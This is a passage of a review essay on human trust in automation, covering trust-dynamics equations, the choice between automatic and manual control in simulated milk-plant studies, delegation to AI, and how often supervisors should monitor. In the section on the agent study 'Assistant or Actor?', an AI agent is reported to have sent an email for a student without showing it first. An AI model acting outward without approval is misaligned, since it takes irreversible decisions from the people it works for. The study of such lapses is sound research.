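| Main experiment, no errors | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.52 |

Dependability ranks first in every row, but the wording of the questions may explain much of this. To rate dependability, operators judged how far they could count on the pump to do its job, which is almost the same as judging how far they trusted it. To rate faith, they judged whether the pump would cope with other states of the system in future, which is a different and harder judgement. At two of the four points, the ratings of predictability and dependability were also so closely correlated that the analysis could not properly separate them.

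The questionnaire's wording cannot explain why the two experiments disagree, because the replication used a translation of Muir and Moray's own. Jieun Lee suggests that people have grown used to automation since the 1980s. Her operators left the pump in automatic mode 64% of the time, compared with 12% in the original. But the replication also differed in culture and in some of the plant's settings, and several of its participants could not tell what kind of error they were dealing with. She later ran the experiment again with engineering students and adapted it to a partly automated car in a driving simulator. Dependability was generally the best predictor there too.

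The case for a fixed order was always weak. This kind of analysis compares operators with one another at a given moment, so it cannot show one person moving through stages, and nine people is a very small sample. Lee and See were probably right to reject stages. Their explanation of why faith came first is more doubtful, because the students in the replication also began with a detailed manual, and faith did not come first for them.

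### After a fault

Whatever trust rests on, it also rises and falls as people work with a machine. In 1992 John Lee and Neville Moray published an experiment on a similar pasteurisation plant, in which operators rated their trust from 1 to 10 after each of 60 trials over three days. An equation that used only the current trial's results would miss the influence of earlier ones, so they fitted a time series. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues write it as follows:

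T(t) = φ₁T(t−1) + A₁P(t) + A₁φ₂P(t−1) + A₂F(t) + A₂φ₃F(t−1) + a(t)

T(t) is trust after trial t. P is the plant's performance, measured as output divided by input, and F indicates whether a fault occurred. A₁ and A₂ are the weights of performance and faults. The three φ terms determine how much of the past carries over, and a(t) is random disturbance. Trust after each trial therefore depends on the previous trust, the results of this trial and the last one, and chance.

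The term φ₁T(t−1) produces a lag. For example, if φ₁ is 0.6, a fault lowers trust by 2 points and everything else stays the same, then one trial later trust is still 1.2 points lower than it would have been without the fault, and two trials later it is 0.72 points lower. The operator is still slightly wary several trials after the fault has gone.

If the fault continues, the losses add up. With the same numbers, trust is down by 2 points after the first trial, 3.2 after the second and 3.9 after the third, and the total loss approaches 5 points as the trials continue. John Lee likewise reports in his dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992), that the effects of both transient and continuous faults were spread over several trials.

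Lee and See call a temporary fault acute and a lasting one chronic. After an acute fault, trust declines and then recovers. A chronic fault lowers trust until operators understand it and learn to work around it. Trust can then grow again even though the fault remains. The equation can account for this recovery because operators who learn to compensate for a bad pump will get more milk through the plant, which raises P while F stays the same.

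The size of a fault is a poor guide to how much it reduces trust. According to Lee and See, a small fault with unpredictable results reduced trust more than a large but constant error, presumably because people can correct for an error they can predict. Muir and Moray found that any sign of incompetence in the automation lowered trust, even if it did not affect the plant's output.

The replication only partly reproduced the original findings. Trust averaged 75 out of 100 when the display had random errors, compared with 83 when it was accurate, but errors in the pump's actual behaviour had no clear effect on overall trust.

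There is no known level of reliability below which people stop trusting a machine. Some studies found that trust falls quickly below a certain level, but the estimates of that level that Lee and See collected range from 60% to 90%.

Lee and Moray's equation fits the data from their plant, but it is hard to use elsewhere. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues point out that it needs a measure of performance and a record of faults for every trial, and that nobody has explained why its terms should be added together. It can also predict trust values outside the scale.

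### Counting successes and failures

Guo and Yang's model needs only a record of whether the machine succeeded or failed each time. It represents trust by a Beta distribution, a curve over the numbers from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two quantities, α and β. Here α stands for good experience and β for bad. The predicted level of trust is the average of the distribution:

trust = α / (α + β)

Each success adds a fixed weight to α, and each failure adds a fixed weight to β. The weights and the starting values of α and β differ from person to person. The starting values represent the person's previous experience of automation.

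As an illustration, the operator might start with α and β both at 2, and give each success a weight of 1 and each failure a weight of 5.

| What happens | α | β | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 20 successes | 22 | 2 | 0.92 |
| 1 failure | 22 | 7 | 0.76 |
| 55 more successes | 77 | 7 | 0.92 |

It thus takes 55 successes to restore the trust lost in one failure. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, a 2021 paper on moment-to-moment changes in trust, reviews earlier findings that failures change trust more than successes do. In Guo and Yang's data, too, most people's weight for failure was larger than their weight for success.

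Some of the imbalance would appear even with equal weights, because trust that is already at 0.92 has little room to rise and a lot of room to fall. If the failure in the table had a weight of only 1, trust would still fall by about 0.04, more than ten times as much as another success would have raised it.

In this model, trust also becomes harder to shift as experience accumulates. The same failure would have cut trust from 0.50 to 0.22 at the start, but another failure after the 55 extra successes would cut it only from 0.92 to 0.87.

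Guo and Yang tested the model on data from 39 people who steered four simulated drones while an imperfect detector looked for threats in the drones' pictures. Each person rated their trust after each of 100 trials. To predict a person's ratings, the model used data from the other 38 people, the person's own first ten ratings and every tenth rating after that. Its typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 for a version of Lee and Moray's equation simplified to use the same information.

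The model's error was 0.059 when it received every second trust rating and 0.085 when it received every twenty-fifth. A designer who wants a machine to track its supervisor's trust therefore has to balance the accuracy of the estimate against how often the machine interrupts the supervisor for a rating.

The model predicts that if a machine consistently works 90% of the time, an operator with the weights in the illustration will eventually settle at a trust of 0.64. If trust is read as an estimate of how often the machine succeeds, this operator is poorly calibrated and will continue to distrust the machine even with more experience.

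A more serious weakness is that the model uses the number of successes and failures but not their order. It gives the same final trust for ten failures followed by a hundred successes as for a hundred successes followed by ten failures. Yet Lee and See report that early experience has a lasting effect, and that trust stays higher when reliability starts high and declines than when it starts low and improves.

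Counting also makes predicted trust fall very slowly when a fault is chronic. Suppose our operator has seen 1,000 successes before the machine breaks down and fails 20 times in a row. Predicted trust is still 0.91, though a real operator would surely trust the machine much less by then. Guo and Yang acknowledge that they assume the machine's ability never changes. Their model works well when that is true, but Lee and Moray's equation is the better starting point when something breaks, because it gives old evidence less weight over time.

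### Differences between people

Not everyone in Guo and Yang's data behaved as the model predicts. Some people's trust swung up and down throughout, and four reported almost no trust from beginning to end. *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (2024) also describes three types of people, found with the same kind of model, and aims to predict someone's type from personal characteristics.

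Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, allow for such differences in another way. Their 51 participants supervised a group of simulated robots that searched a 50 km by 50 km region for 30 survivors. Participants chose how widely to spread the robots, since a wider formation searched faster but detected survivors less reliably. They also solved subtraction problems for points, and reported whenever their trust went up or down. If someone reported nothing for 45 seconds, the simulation paused and prompted them about their trust.

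The model is called a switched linear model. At each step, trust is worked out from three things:

T(k+1) = A·T(k) + B·P(k) + G

A determines how much of the present trust carries over, B determines how strongly trust responds to performance, and G is a constant that raises or lowers trust. P measures performance against expectation by comparing the robots' recent success in finding survivors with their longer record. The model uses one set of values for A, B and G when performance is below expectation and another when it meets or exceeds expectation. Other settings apply when trust is near 0% or 100%, to keep it within those limits.

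The switch lets the model describe people who lose trust quickly and regain it slowly, or the reverse, while keeping each half a simple, readable equation. An ordinary linear model has to treat good and bad performance alike. The model of Williams and colleagues can also reduce the influence of old evidence over time, which Guo and Yang's cannot do.

Williams and colleagues grouped the participants by how their trust carried over. About 59% were "ambivalent", gaining and losing trust at roughly the same rate; 33% were "pessimistic", losing it faster than they gained it; and 8% were "optimistic", gaining it faster than they lost it. Even the ambivalent group responded nearly three times as strongly to changes in performance below par as to changes above it. This fits the usual finding that failures affect trust more than successes do, though the optimistic group shows that it does not hold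 for everyone.

The groups may also be useful in practice, because a machine could assign a new supervisor to one of them after a few reports instead of learning a separate model for each person. Williams and colleagues compared the largest prediction error for each kind of model in a second session. Every group model did better than a single model for everybody. The pessimistic and optimistic models also did better than models fitted to individuals, which had probably overfitted to chance variation in one session.

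These gains are promising but probably overstated. The optimistic group had only about four people, and the largest error among four people tends to be smaller than the largest among fifty, whichever model is used. The values for the pessimistic group are also strange, because B is negative in both settings, which means that better performance lowers trust within each setting. People are unlikely to behave this way, and one session probably provided too little data to estimate B reliably.

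All these equations assume that the supervisor sees how the machine performs. Lee and See point out that this often depends on whether the supervisor is using it. People can watch a system that highlights possible targets even if they ignore its advice, but they cannot see how well an automatic pump controller works while they run the pump by hand. This may be why trust does not fully recover when a controller improves. It could also turn a small difference in trust between two operators into a large one, because the more trusting operator switches the controller on and sees it work, while the other keeps to manual control and learns nothing that would change their mind.

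## Choosing between automatic and manual control

An operator who can run a pump by hand or leave it to a controller has to choose between them, and the usual explanation of the choice starts from trust. As an argument, it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Operators' trust in the automation follows how well it performs.
2. Operators compare this trust with their self-confidence, which is their belief in their own ability to do the task by hand.
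3. The difference drives the choice. Operators use the automation if they trust it more than they trust themselves, and otherwise do the task by hand.
4. So changing operators' trust changes how much they use the automation.

The conclusion depends on all three premises, and on trust causing the choice between automatic and manual control rather than merely correlating with it. It is attractive because it offers designers a single remedy for both misuse and disuse.

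### The milk plant and its switches

The best-known tests used the simulated pasteurisation plant in which Muir and Moray studied how trust grows. Jieun Lee, who rebuilt the plant, describes the pump's two modes. In manual mode, the operator types in a target rate for the pump. In automatic mode, a controller matches the pump's rate to the flow of milk coming into the vat. The operator tries to keep about 500 litres in the vat, and the plant shuts down if the vat runs dry. The operator's score is the share of milk leaving the vat that ends up properly pasteurised.

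The experimenters could make the pump run 10% faster than its target, or make it miss the target by a random amount. They could also add a constant or random error to the display.

Muir and Moray found a high positive correlation between operators' trust in the automation and their use of it. Operators preferred to do the job by hand when they distrusted the automation. The experiment that Jieun Lee repeated had only six operators, all male engineering students.

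John Lee and Neville Moray then used a version of the plant with three automatic controllers, and asked operators about their self-confidence as well as their trust. Lee reports in his dissertation that the two ratings together matched how operators divided the work between themselves and the controllers. He repeated the experiment with different faults and got the same result. In Lee and See's summary, operators with high self-confidence and low trust tended to choose manual control, and those with low self-confidence tended to choose automatic.

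### Trust minus self-confidence

A logistic function is a convenient way to write this down, because it turns any difference between the two ratings into a probability between 0 and 1:

P(automatic) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(T − S)))

T is trust and S is self-confidence, both on the same scale. The slope k determines how sharply the choice responds to the difference between them. When T and S are equal, the operator is equally likely to choose automatic or manual control.

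For example, if the slope is 1, an operator who rates her trust at 7 out of 10 and her self-confidence at 5 chooses automatic control with a probability of 0.88. If a fault cuts her trust to 4, the probability falls to 0.27. But if the fault also makes the plant harder to run by hand, and her self-confidence drops to 2, the probability is still 0.88, because it depends only on the difference between the two ratings.

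The formula treats each choice as a fresh one. John Lee's own model was a time series, which also allowed for what the operator had been doing before. A simplified version looks like this:

A(t) = φA(t−1) + w[T(t) − S(t)] + b + a(t)

A(t) is the share of trial t that the operator spends in automatic control. φ is how much of the previous trial's share carries over, w is the weight given to trust minus self-confidence, b is the operator's bias for or against automation, and a(t) is random disturbance.

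Because of the carry-over, use of automatic control changes more slowly than trust. Suppose φ is 0.6, and a fault lowers trust so far that an operator who used automatic control 80% of the time would eventually settle at 20%. She uses it for 56% of the next trial, then 42%, then 33%. An experimenter who looked only at those three trials would find that use did not match trust, even though trust was driving use throughout.

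John Lee's model explained from 60.9% to 86.5% of the variation in how much operators used the controllers. This is the strongest evidence for the argument, but it is not the share explained by trust alone, because the model also includes previous use and personal bias. Those would predict well even if trust hardly mattered, since someone who used the controller on the last trial will probably use it on this one. The biases corresponded to the operators' general attitudes towards automation, so they did more than improve the model's fit. Some people evidently arrive with a preference for automatic or manual control, and their ratings of a particular controller only modify that preference.

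### Staying with manual control until the plant fails

Inertia is more than a minor complication because it does not work equally in both directions. In *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process*, Lee and Moray (1992) examined how operators of the plant behaved before severe accidents. They found that operators switched to manual when a fault made automatic control impossible, but very few switched to automatic when a disturbance made the plant hard to control by hand. The rest continued by hand, even when this led to a catastrophic failure.

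Engaging the automation took the same number of keystrokes as entering a manual command, so the effort of switching cannot explain why operators who were struggling to control the plant by hand continued to do so. Lee and Moray concluded that operators were biased towards continuing with manual control.

This seems to conflict with the third premise. An operator who is visibly failing should lose self-confidence, and the difference between trust and self-confidence should then favour the controller. In the illustration above, if trust stays at 7 and self-confidence drops from 5 to 3, the probability of automatic control rises to 0.98. Perhaps the operators' self-confidence did not fall because they blamed the disturbance rather than themselves. They may also have doubted that the controller could cope with a disturbance it had not yet handled. Either explanation would be consistent with the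 formula. It is also possible that people in serious difficulty stop comparing the alternatives, in which case the formula would not describe their choices.

Whatever the reason, the result limits what supervision can achieve. Lee and Moray thought operators could be relied on to take over from a faulty automatic controller, but not to switch to a good one when their own manual control was going badly.

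### How closely use follows trust

Jieun Lee repeated the plant experiment twice and found a much weaker link between trust and use than Muir and Moray had reported. In her first replication, the correlation between overall trust in the pump and time in automatic mode was 0.31, so trust accounted for about a tenth of the variation in use. Of the nine operators whose data she analysed, three used only automatic control and three used only manual, although the trust ratings of all six went up and down.

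The second replication had twelve engineering students, six women and six men. Two let the plant crash, and the other ten each completed nine runs. This time the correlation was 0.09 and not statistically significant. The operators reported trusting the pump in 75 of the 90 runs but preferred the automatic controller in only 27.

These students also rated their self-confidence in running the pump, so their results test the difference directly.

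| Trust compared with self-confidence | Runs | Time in automatic mode | Manual pump adjustments per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust higher | 33 | 31% | 19 |
| Trust lower | 49 | 25% | 45 |
| Equal | 8 | 18% | 22 |

Operators who trusted the pump more than themselves used automatic control only six percentage points more than those who trusted themselves more. They also adjusted the pump by hand less than half as often. Trust and self-confidence were correlated at 0.59, so they tended to rise together, which left less difference between them to influence how operators controlled the pump.

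The replications are a poor test of trust in the controller itself, so their weak correlations are limited evidence. Trust ratings averaged about 80 out of 100 in both replications and varied too little to predict much. The questionnaire also asked about trust in the pump, whereas the operators were choosing between automatic and manual control. A pump that runs 10% too fast does so whether the operator or the controller sets its target, so an operator could distrust the pump thoroughly and still have no reason to take over from the controller.

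In the wider literature, Patton and Wickens found a low average correlation across people between trust in automation and dependence on it. Parasuraman and Riley thought the use of automation was hard to predict because it depends on workload and risk as well as trust, these factors interact, and people differ greatly. Jieun Lee cites 1994 work by Riley suggesting that risk and workload may affect the choice between automatic and manual control more than trust does.

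Lee and See point out that operators may knowingly accept worse performance for a while to learn how the system behaves. Their choices during that time do not express a preference for automatic or manual control, and a log of their switching would look like distrust or overtrust when they were only experimenting.

### Does belief keep up with performance?

Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) tested the premises separately in a larger experiment with AI, reported in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*. They recruited 240 American adults to check grammar, plan trips and answer questions about pictures. Each person did ten trials of each task, for a total of 7,200 choices. On every trial, they either answered themselves or let a simulated AI answer for them, and then saw the correct answer. The AI was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures,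 whatever the order of the tasks. After each trial, people estimated the chance that the AI's next answer would be right and rated their confidence in themselves.

Biswas and colleagues compared each change in these estimates with the change that Bayes' rule would prescribe:

change in belief = (outcome − current belief) / (n₀ + t)

The outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Here t is the number of answers seen so far in the task, including this one, and n₀ is the number of earlier answers to which the person's starting belief is equivalent. Suppose someone starts with a belief of 60%, held as firmly as if she had already seen nine answers (n₀ = 9). If the first answer in the task is wrong, her belief should fall by 0.60/10, or six percentage points, to 54%.

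People's beliefs moved in the right direction but only about half as far as they should have, which would leave her at 57%. People also carried their beliefs from one task to the next. Someone who finished a task with a belief ten points higher than another person's began the next task about three points higher.

Biswas and colleagues treat this carry-over as irrational because the tasks were unrelated. That seems too strict, since the same AI did all three tasks, and a person who knows nothing else about it can reasonably take its success at one as weak evidence about another. Still, the result qualifies the first premise, because people's beliefs about how well an AI does a given task depend partly on how it did other tasks and take time to adjust to its current performance.

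People's general attitude toward automation also matters. Before seeing any answers in a task, people who scored one point higher on a five-point scale of readiness to trust automation expected the AI to be right about eight percentage points more often. This resembles the personal bias in John Lee's model, but it appears in people's expectations as well as their choices.

### Weighing the machine against oneself

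Biswas and colleagues also estimated how belief in the AI and self-confidence affected the choice in a single logistic model. With each rating scaled from 0 to 1, the weights were +1.92 for belief and −1.54 for self-confidence. Subtracting self-confidence from trust assumes that the two weights are equal and opposite, which looks like a fair approximation given the uncertainty in each.

The effects are modest, however. The odds of delegating go up by about 21% if belief in the AI rises by ten points out of 100, and go down by about 14% if self-confidence rises by the same amount. On a ten-point scale, the slopes are between 0.15 and 0.2, far below the slope of 1 in the illustration. For the operator whose trust fell from 7 to 4, a slope of 0.19 for trust would reduce the probability of automatic control from 0.88 to about 0.81, rather than to 0.27.

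The comparison is rough because an estimate of accuracy is narrower than trust, careless ratings make any slope look flatter than it is, and the stakes were low. But it shows why we can conclude little from the form of the equation. Trust can push the choice in the direction the argument requires without changing most choices.

Other experiments support the idea that people compare a machine's ability with their own. Lee and See describe a study of a car navigation aid by Kantowitz and colleagues. When the aid made errors, trust and reliance fell more among drivers in a familiar city than among those in an unfamiliar one. Drivers in the familiar city had more confidence in finding their own way, though the aid's errors were no worse there.

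People may be biased when they weigh their trust in automation against their confidence in themselves. Lee and See report that Liu, Fuld and Wickens built automation that imitated each person's own behaviour and performed exactly as well as that person did, but people still had more confidence in themselves. If people choose between automatic and manual control by comparing trust with self-confidence, this bias will produce disuse even among those who judge the automation correctly.

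Experience can change both trust in automation and self-confidence. When Victor Riley compared students with pilots, the students tended to be more self-confident and to distrust the automation, and they were less inclined to give it tasks. Lee and See attribute the difference to the pilots' greater familiarity with automation. Pilots also differ from students in many other ways, including their training, so the comparison cannot show that familiarity alone was responsible. Still, it shows that experiments on undergraduates, who supplied much of the evidence from the milk plant, can be a poor guide to how professionals will delegate.

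### Delegating to a machine or a colleague

If trust in a machine works like trust in a person, people should delegate to both in the same way. Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan tested this in 2000 with another pasteurisation plant. Some participants could hand control of the pump to an automatic controller. Others could hand it to what they thought was another operator, but the same controller ran the pump in both cases. Any difference in behaviour therefore had to come from what participants believed about their partner.

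According to Lee and See, trust developed similarly in people with a machine partner and people with a supposed human partner, and it dropped quickly in both groups when the partner's performance declined. But trust was more closely related to delegation when the partner was a machine. With a supposed human partner, people were also more likely to hand over control of the pump if they thought others saw them as less trustworthy. This belief had no such effect on delegation to the machine.

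Lewandowsky and colleagues suggested that responsibility could explain the difference. An operator who delegates to a machine may still feel answerable for the result, whereas two people can share the blame. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment varied the identity of the partner, not who was responsible. The result is mildly encouraging for the argument about trust, because it suggests that delegating to machines is simpler than delegating to people and involves fewer social considerations.

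Lee and See describe work by Dzindolet and colleagues in which people were more likely to reject help from an automated aid than from a human, even though they said they preferred automated aids.

### Trusting an AI and checking it anyway

Besides doing a task themselves or handing it over, people who use AI can often let it do the work and then check the result. *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati, 2026) reports a study of 56 students at the Politecnico di Milano that included this third option.

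Each student watched seven short videos of everyday activities and answered a question about the order of events in each. They then saw an answer attributed to an AI and rated their trust in the system from 0 to 4. Finally, they chose what they would do if they needed a summary of a similar video: refuse the AI's help, use it and verify the result, or delegate the task fully. The table shows how many times students made each choice.

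| Trust rating | Refuse | Use and verify | Delegate fully |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 30 | 20 | 1 |
| 2 | 56 | 64 | 2 |
| 3 | 26 | 109 | 18 |
| 4 | 0 | 37 | 27 |

Across the 392 trials, trust and intended delegation correlated at 0.52. The link within each person was stronger. When a student's trust was one point above their own average, their odds of choosing a stronger form of delegation were about 15 times as high, which would raise a probability of 50% to 94%. The low correlations across people in other studies are therefore compatible with a strong effect within each person.

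In 79.3% of the trials with a trust rating of 3 or 4, the students refused the AI's help or chose to verify it. Even at the highest rating, fewer than half chose full delegation. Almost nobody delegated fully without high trust, so in this study trust was nearly necessary for full delegation, but far from sufficient.

The 79.3% figure depends on counting verification as keeping control. But someone who lets an AI write a summary and then checks it has also handed over most of the work. If both checked and unchecked use count as delegation, the students delegated in 88% of the high-trust trials and in about 50% of the others. Trust then seems to predict well whether people use an AI at all, but less well whether they use it unchecked.

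The students also chose stronger forms of delegation as the study went on, although their trust showed no matching trend. With each successive video, the odds of choosing a stronger form rose by about 22% after allowing for trust, enough to more than triple the odds over seven videos. Chiatti and colleagues regard the finding as exploratory, since the students could have been learning, growing comfortable or getting tired. If the finding holds up, people may come to delegate more through habit alone.

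These results describe only what students said they would do. The students did not hand over any actual work, and their choices had no consequences. They also made those choices immediately after rating their trust, which may have encouraged them to be consistent. Chiatti and colleagues propose recording real delegation in later studies by logging which parts of a task people assign to the AI, what they check and when they take back control.

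### Changing trust to change use

A correlation between trust and use does not show that trust causes use, because a fault that lowers trust also gives operators a practical reason to switch to manual control. Using a machine can also increase trust in it. A better test is to change trust without changing the machine. Jieun Lee describes a 2018 driving study by Körber and colleagues that did roughly this by giving some drivers introductory information meant to promote trust in an automated driving system. The information changed how much drivers relied on the system, and those encouraged to trust it paid less attention. Persuasion can therefore affect behaviour, though it may have worked as much by changing what drivers thought the system could do as by changing how they felt about it.

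Raising trust can also backfire. Lee and See, citing Dzindolet and colleagues, note that people who expect automation to be perfect may stop using it when they find that it is not.

Sometimes trust is not the main obstacle. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) asked 20 computer science students to do five everyday tasks with OpenClaw, an AI agent that can read files, run commands and send messages. After each task, the students rated from 1 to 5 how much they trusted the agent and how much they wanted it to ask before acting.

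| Task | Success | Trust | Wish for approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check an assignment before submission | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The agent sent the email without showing it to the student first. All 20 students identified this as a risk, though most thought the email itself was adequate or good. One had explicitly told the agent to send it but still thought it should have waited for a person to review the message. Pochampally and colleagues call this "delegation regret", meaning the user is unhappy that the agent acted without authorisation, even though it did the job competently.

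They suggest that students wanted control because an email reaches someone else and cannot be recalled. The submission check had higher stakes, but the agent only reported which file was ready, and the student could verify that before acting. This explanation is sensible, but the tasks differed in several ways. The email also had the lowest success rating, so some of the lost trust may simply reflect a judgement that the agent did this task less well.

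The wish for approval is harder to explain that way. Trust differed by less than one point between the email and the other tasks, while the wish for approval differed by about two. The students were willing to let the agent write the message but wanted to decide whether to send it, and thinking more highly of its writing would not necessarily have changed their minds. Fifteen of the 20 asked for better previews before the agent acts. A preview would let them delegate the writing and keep the final decision without having to trust the agent more.

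## Monitoring: how often the supervisor looks

A preview appears when there is something to check. Most automation gives no such cue, so the supervisor has to decide how often to look at it. Looking takes time away from other work, so a supervisor can look too often as well as too rarely. To judge whether someone monitors poorly, we need some idea of how often they should have looked.

### How fast the signal moves

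The psychologist John Senders took an answer from communications engineering. A pointer on a dial may swing slowly or quickly, and its bandwidth, W, is the highest frequency in its movement, in hertz (cycles per second). According to the Nyquist–Shannon sampling theorem, regular samples can capture such a signal completely if there are at least two for every cycle of its highest frequency. An observer who wants to keep track of the pointer therefore needs:

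looks per second = 2W

A signal of 0.05 hertz needs 0.1 looks per second, or one every ten seconds. A signal of 0.5 hertz needs one every second.

*Visual Sampling Processes Revisited* (Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter, 2018) describes how Senders tested this in the 1960s. Five students watched four dials for an hour a day over 30 days and pressed a key whenever a pointer crossed a threshold. They looked at each dial about 0.05 + 2.44W times per second, close to the rule. Five other students then watched six dials and looked at each one 0.18 + 0.61W times per second. The table shows what the six-dial equation implies for three of those dials.

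| Bandwidth | Time between looks under the 2W rule | Time between looks on Senders's six-dial line |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 Hz | 16.7 seconds | 5.0 seconds |
| 0.12 Hz | 4.2 seconds | 3.9 seconds |
| 0.48 Hz | 1.0 second | 2.1 seconds |

People looked at the slow dials much more than they needed to and at the fast ones too little. A heavier load can't be the whole reason, because the bandwidths in both experiments add up to 1.2 hertz, which requires 2.4 looks per second in total. Senders thought people might forget what the slow dials had shown and look again. When Eisma and colleagues repeated the six-dial experiment with 86 students and a modern eye tracker, they got almost the same line.

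The rule also assumes an observer who wants to reconstruct the whole signal. Senders, Elkind and colleagues (1966), in *An Investigation of the Visual Sampling Behaviour of Human Observers*, point out that most people reading real instruments only want to know whether a value has gone outside its limits. Such an observer should look again sooner at a pointer that was near the limit last time. Senders could not test this because his equipment did not record the pointers and the eyes together. Eisma and colleagues could, and found that their student participants were two to three times as likely to be looking at a dial when its pointer was at the threshold as when it was 45 degrees away. Even so, the students pressed the key in time for only about half of the threshold crossings.

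### What a look is worth

Bandwidth is little help with a machine that runs smoothly for weeks and then fails, and the 2W rule ignores both what the supervisor gives up by looking and what a look might prevent. In 1970 Sheridan asked how long a supervisor should wait between looks to get the most value overall. In his procedure, the supervisor resets the controls at each look, using the best information available. Because that information goes out of date, the supervisor estimates in advance what fresh information would be worth, and looks again when it is worth more than what looking would require giving up.

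The same reasoning gives a simple rule for faults. A check pays when

p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that there is a fault, d is the chance that the check will catch it, L is the loss that catching it avoids, and c is the cost of checking.

Suppose one action in 1,000 is faulty, a fault that gets through wastes 10,000 seconds of work, and a check takes 5 seconds. A checker who catches 89% of faults saves an average of 8.9 seconds of work per check, which is more than the check takes. One who catches 13.6% saves only 1.4 seconds and would do better not to check. Both catch rates come from an experiment on approving an AI agent's requests. With these numbers, the break-even catch rate is 50%. If faults were ten times rarer, even a perfect checker would save only 1 second per 5-second check.

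A supervisor who watches a continuous process needs an interval rather than a yes or no. Suppose faults arise at random at a rate of r per second, each one costs h for every second that it goes unnoticed, and a look always reveals a fault. If the supervisor looks every T seconds, a fault goes unnoticed for T/2 seconds on average. The total cost per second is then c/T for looking plus rhT/2 for late discovery, and it is lowest when

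T = √(2c / rh)

If a look takes 5 seconds, a fault occurs every 10,000 seconds on average, and each second of delay adds 10 seconds of repair work, the best interval between looks is 100 seconds. If faults become a hundred times rarer, the best interval is 1,000 seconds. So a supervisor is right to look less often at a more reliable machine, but should still look a tenth as often if it fails a hundredth as often.

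Trust affects this calculation through the chance of a fault, since a supervisor who trusts a machine expects few faults. The other quantities have little to do with trust. A supervisor may look rarely because a failure would do little harm, because other work is more urgent, or because they know they wouldn't recognise a fault if they saw one.

People can look too often as well as too rarely. When Sheridan and Rouse had people predict a randomly varying signal, the participants tended to avoid long intervals even where the best strategy called for them. Senders's students were similarly reluctant to go long without checking a slow dial.

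### Waiting for something rare

Most automation, unlike dials that move all the time, gives the supervisor long stretches with nothing to see. In 1948 Norman Mackworth published experiments in which people watched a pointer step round a blank clock face for two hours and reported the occasional double step. They detected fewer double steps after about the first half hour. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement, and it is the basis for Bainbridge's complaint that monitoring is an impossible job. Sharpe and Tyndall (2025), in *The Sustained Attention Paradox*, argue that perfect vigilance is impossible in principle, which would mean that training or motivation could not fully prevent the decline.

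Unlike Mackworth's observers, supervisors usually have other work to do while they monitor. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh studied this situation in 1993 with a simple flight simulation. Participants steered a cursor and managed fuel by hand while automation monitored the engine gauges and corrected malfunctions. They had to step in when the automation failed to correct one. For some participants, the automation's reliability stayed at 87.5% or at 56.25% throughout. For others, it switched between the two every ten minutes.

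Participants caught about 33% of the automation's failures when its reliability was constant and about 82% when it varied. The difference appeared after roughly 20 minutes. In a second experiment, monitoring the gauges was the only task, and participants caught nearly all the failures regardless of how reliable the automation was.

This result does not fit well with explanations based on boredom. Young and Stanton propose in *Attention and automation* that a person's capacity for attention shrinks when the work demands little of it, so an underloaded operator has less attention available when something goes wrong. If that were the main cause, people with only the gauges to watch should have done worst, but they did best. However, the sessions lasted only 30 minutes, and capacity might shrink over a longer watch.

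Competition from other tasks fits better as an explanation. In *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment*, Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues (2019) gave 96 people several automated displays that were 70%, 85% or 95% reliable. Participants detected failures less well when their workload was high, and they overlooked the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms. A false alarm prompts the supervisor to check, but the supervisor has to notice a miss unprompted.

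Automation can also influence where people look. *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (2025) studied people in an air traffic control simulation who had one system that detected conflicts between aircraft and a simpler one that highlighted aircraft. They were worse at noticing that the conflict detector had failed if the highlighting failed too. They apparently relied on the highlighting to direct their attention, so a second aid is a poor safeguard if it can fail in the same situations as the first.

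### Trust and the *Royal Majesty*

Muir and Moray found that the more operators trusted the automation in their milk plant, the less they monitored it, as the simplest account of trust predicts. As with the use of automation, though, the correlation does not show that trust is the cause, because a pump that works badly both reduces operators' trust and warrants more frequent monitoring.

The grounding of the *Royal Majesty* is the usual example of too much trust in automation, but the ship's GPS receiver also gave little sign that it had lost its signal. In June 1995, soon after the ship left Bermuda for Boston, the cable to its GPS antenna came loose. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from speed and heading and doesn't account for drift from wind and current. It sounded a brief alarm, and after that only small letters on its display showed the change. The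 autopilot kept steering by the estimated positions, and the ship was about 17 miles off course when it ran aground near Nantucket.

The officers had checked their position regularly throughout the voyage. But they took it from the same GPS receiver that the autopilot used, so each check was bound to agree with the autopilot. They did not compare the GPS with Loran-C, the ship's independent radio navigation system. Near the end, one officer mistook a radar echo for a buoy he was expecting, and another told the captain that they had passed a second buoy, although he had not seen it.

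In terms of the rule above, the officers' checks had almost no chance of catching this fault, so checking the same display twice as often would not have helped. The US National Transportation Safety Board blamed their over-reliance on the automation, and trust in the GPS probably explains why nobody consulted the Loran-C, but that does not mean they checked the display too seldom.

### The dispute over complacency

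Researchers often call poor monitoring of reliable automation "complacency", and Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh used the word for their own result. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 that a missed fault does not show complacency, because a supervisor with several things to watch will miss some faults even with the best strategy. They argued that complacency means looking less often than that strategy requires, so researchers have to work out the best strategy and then record where people look.

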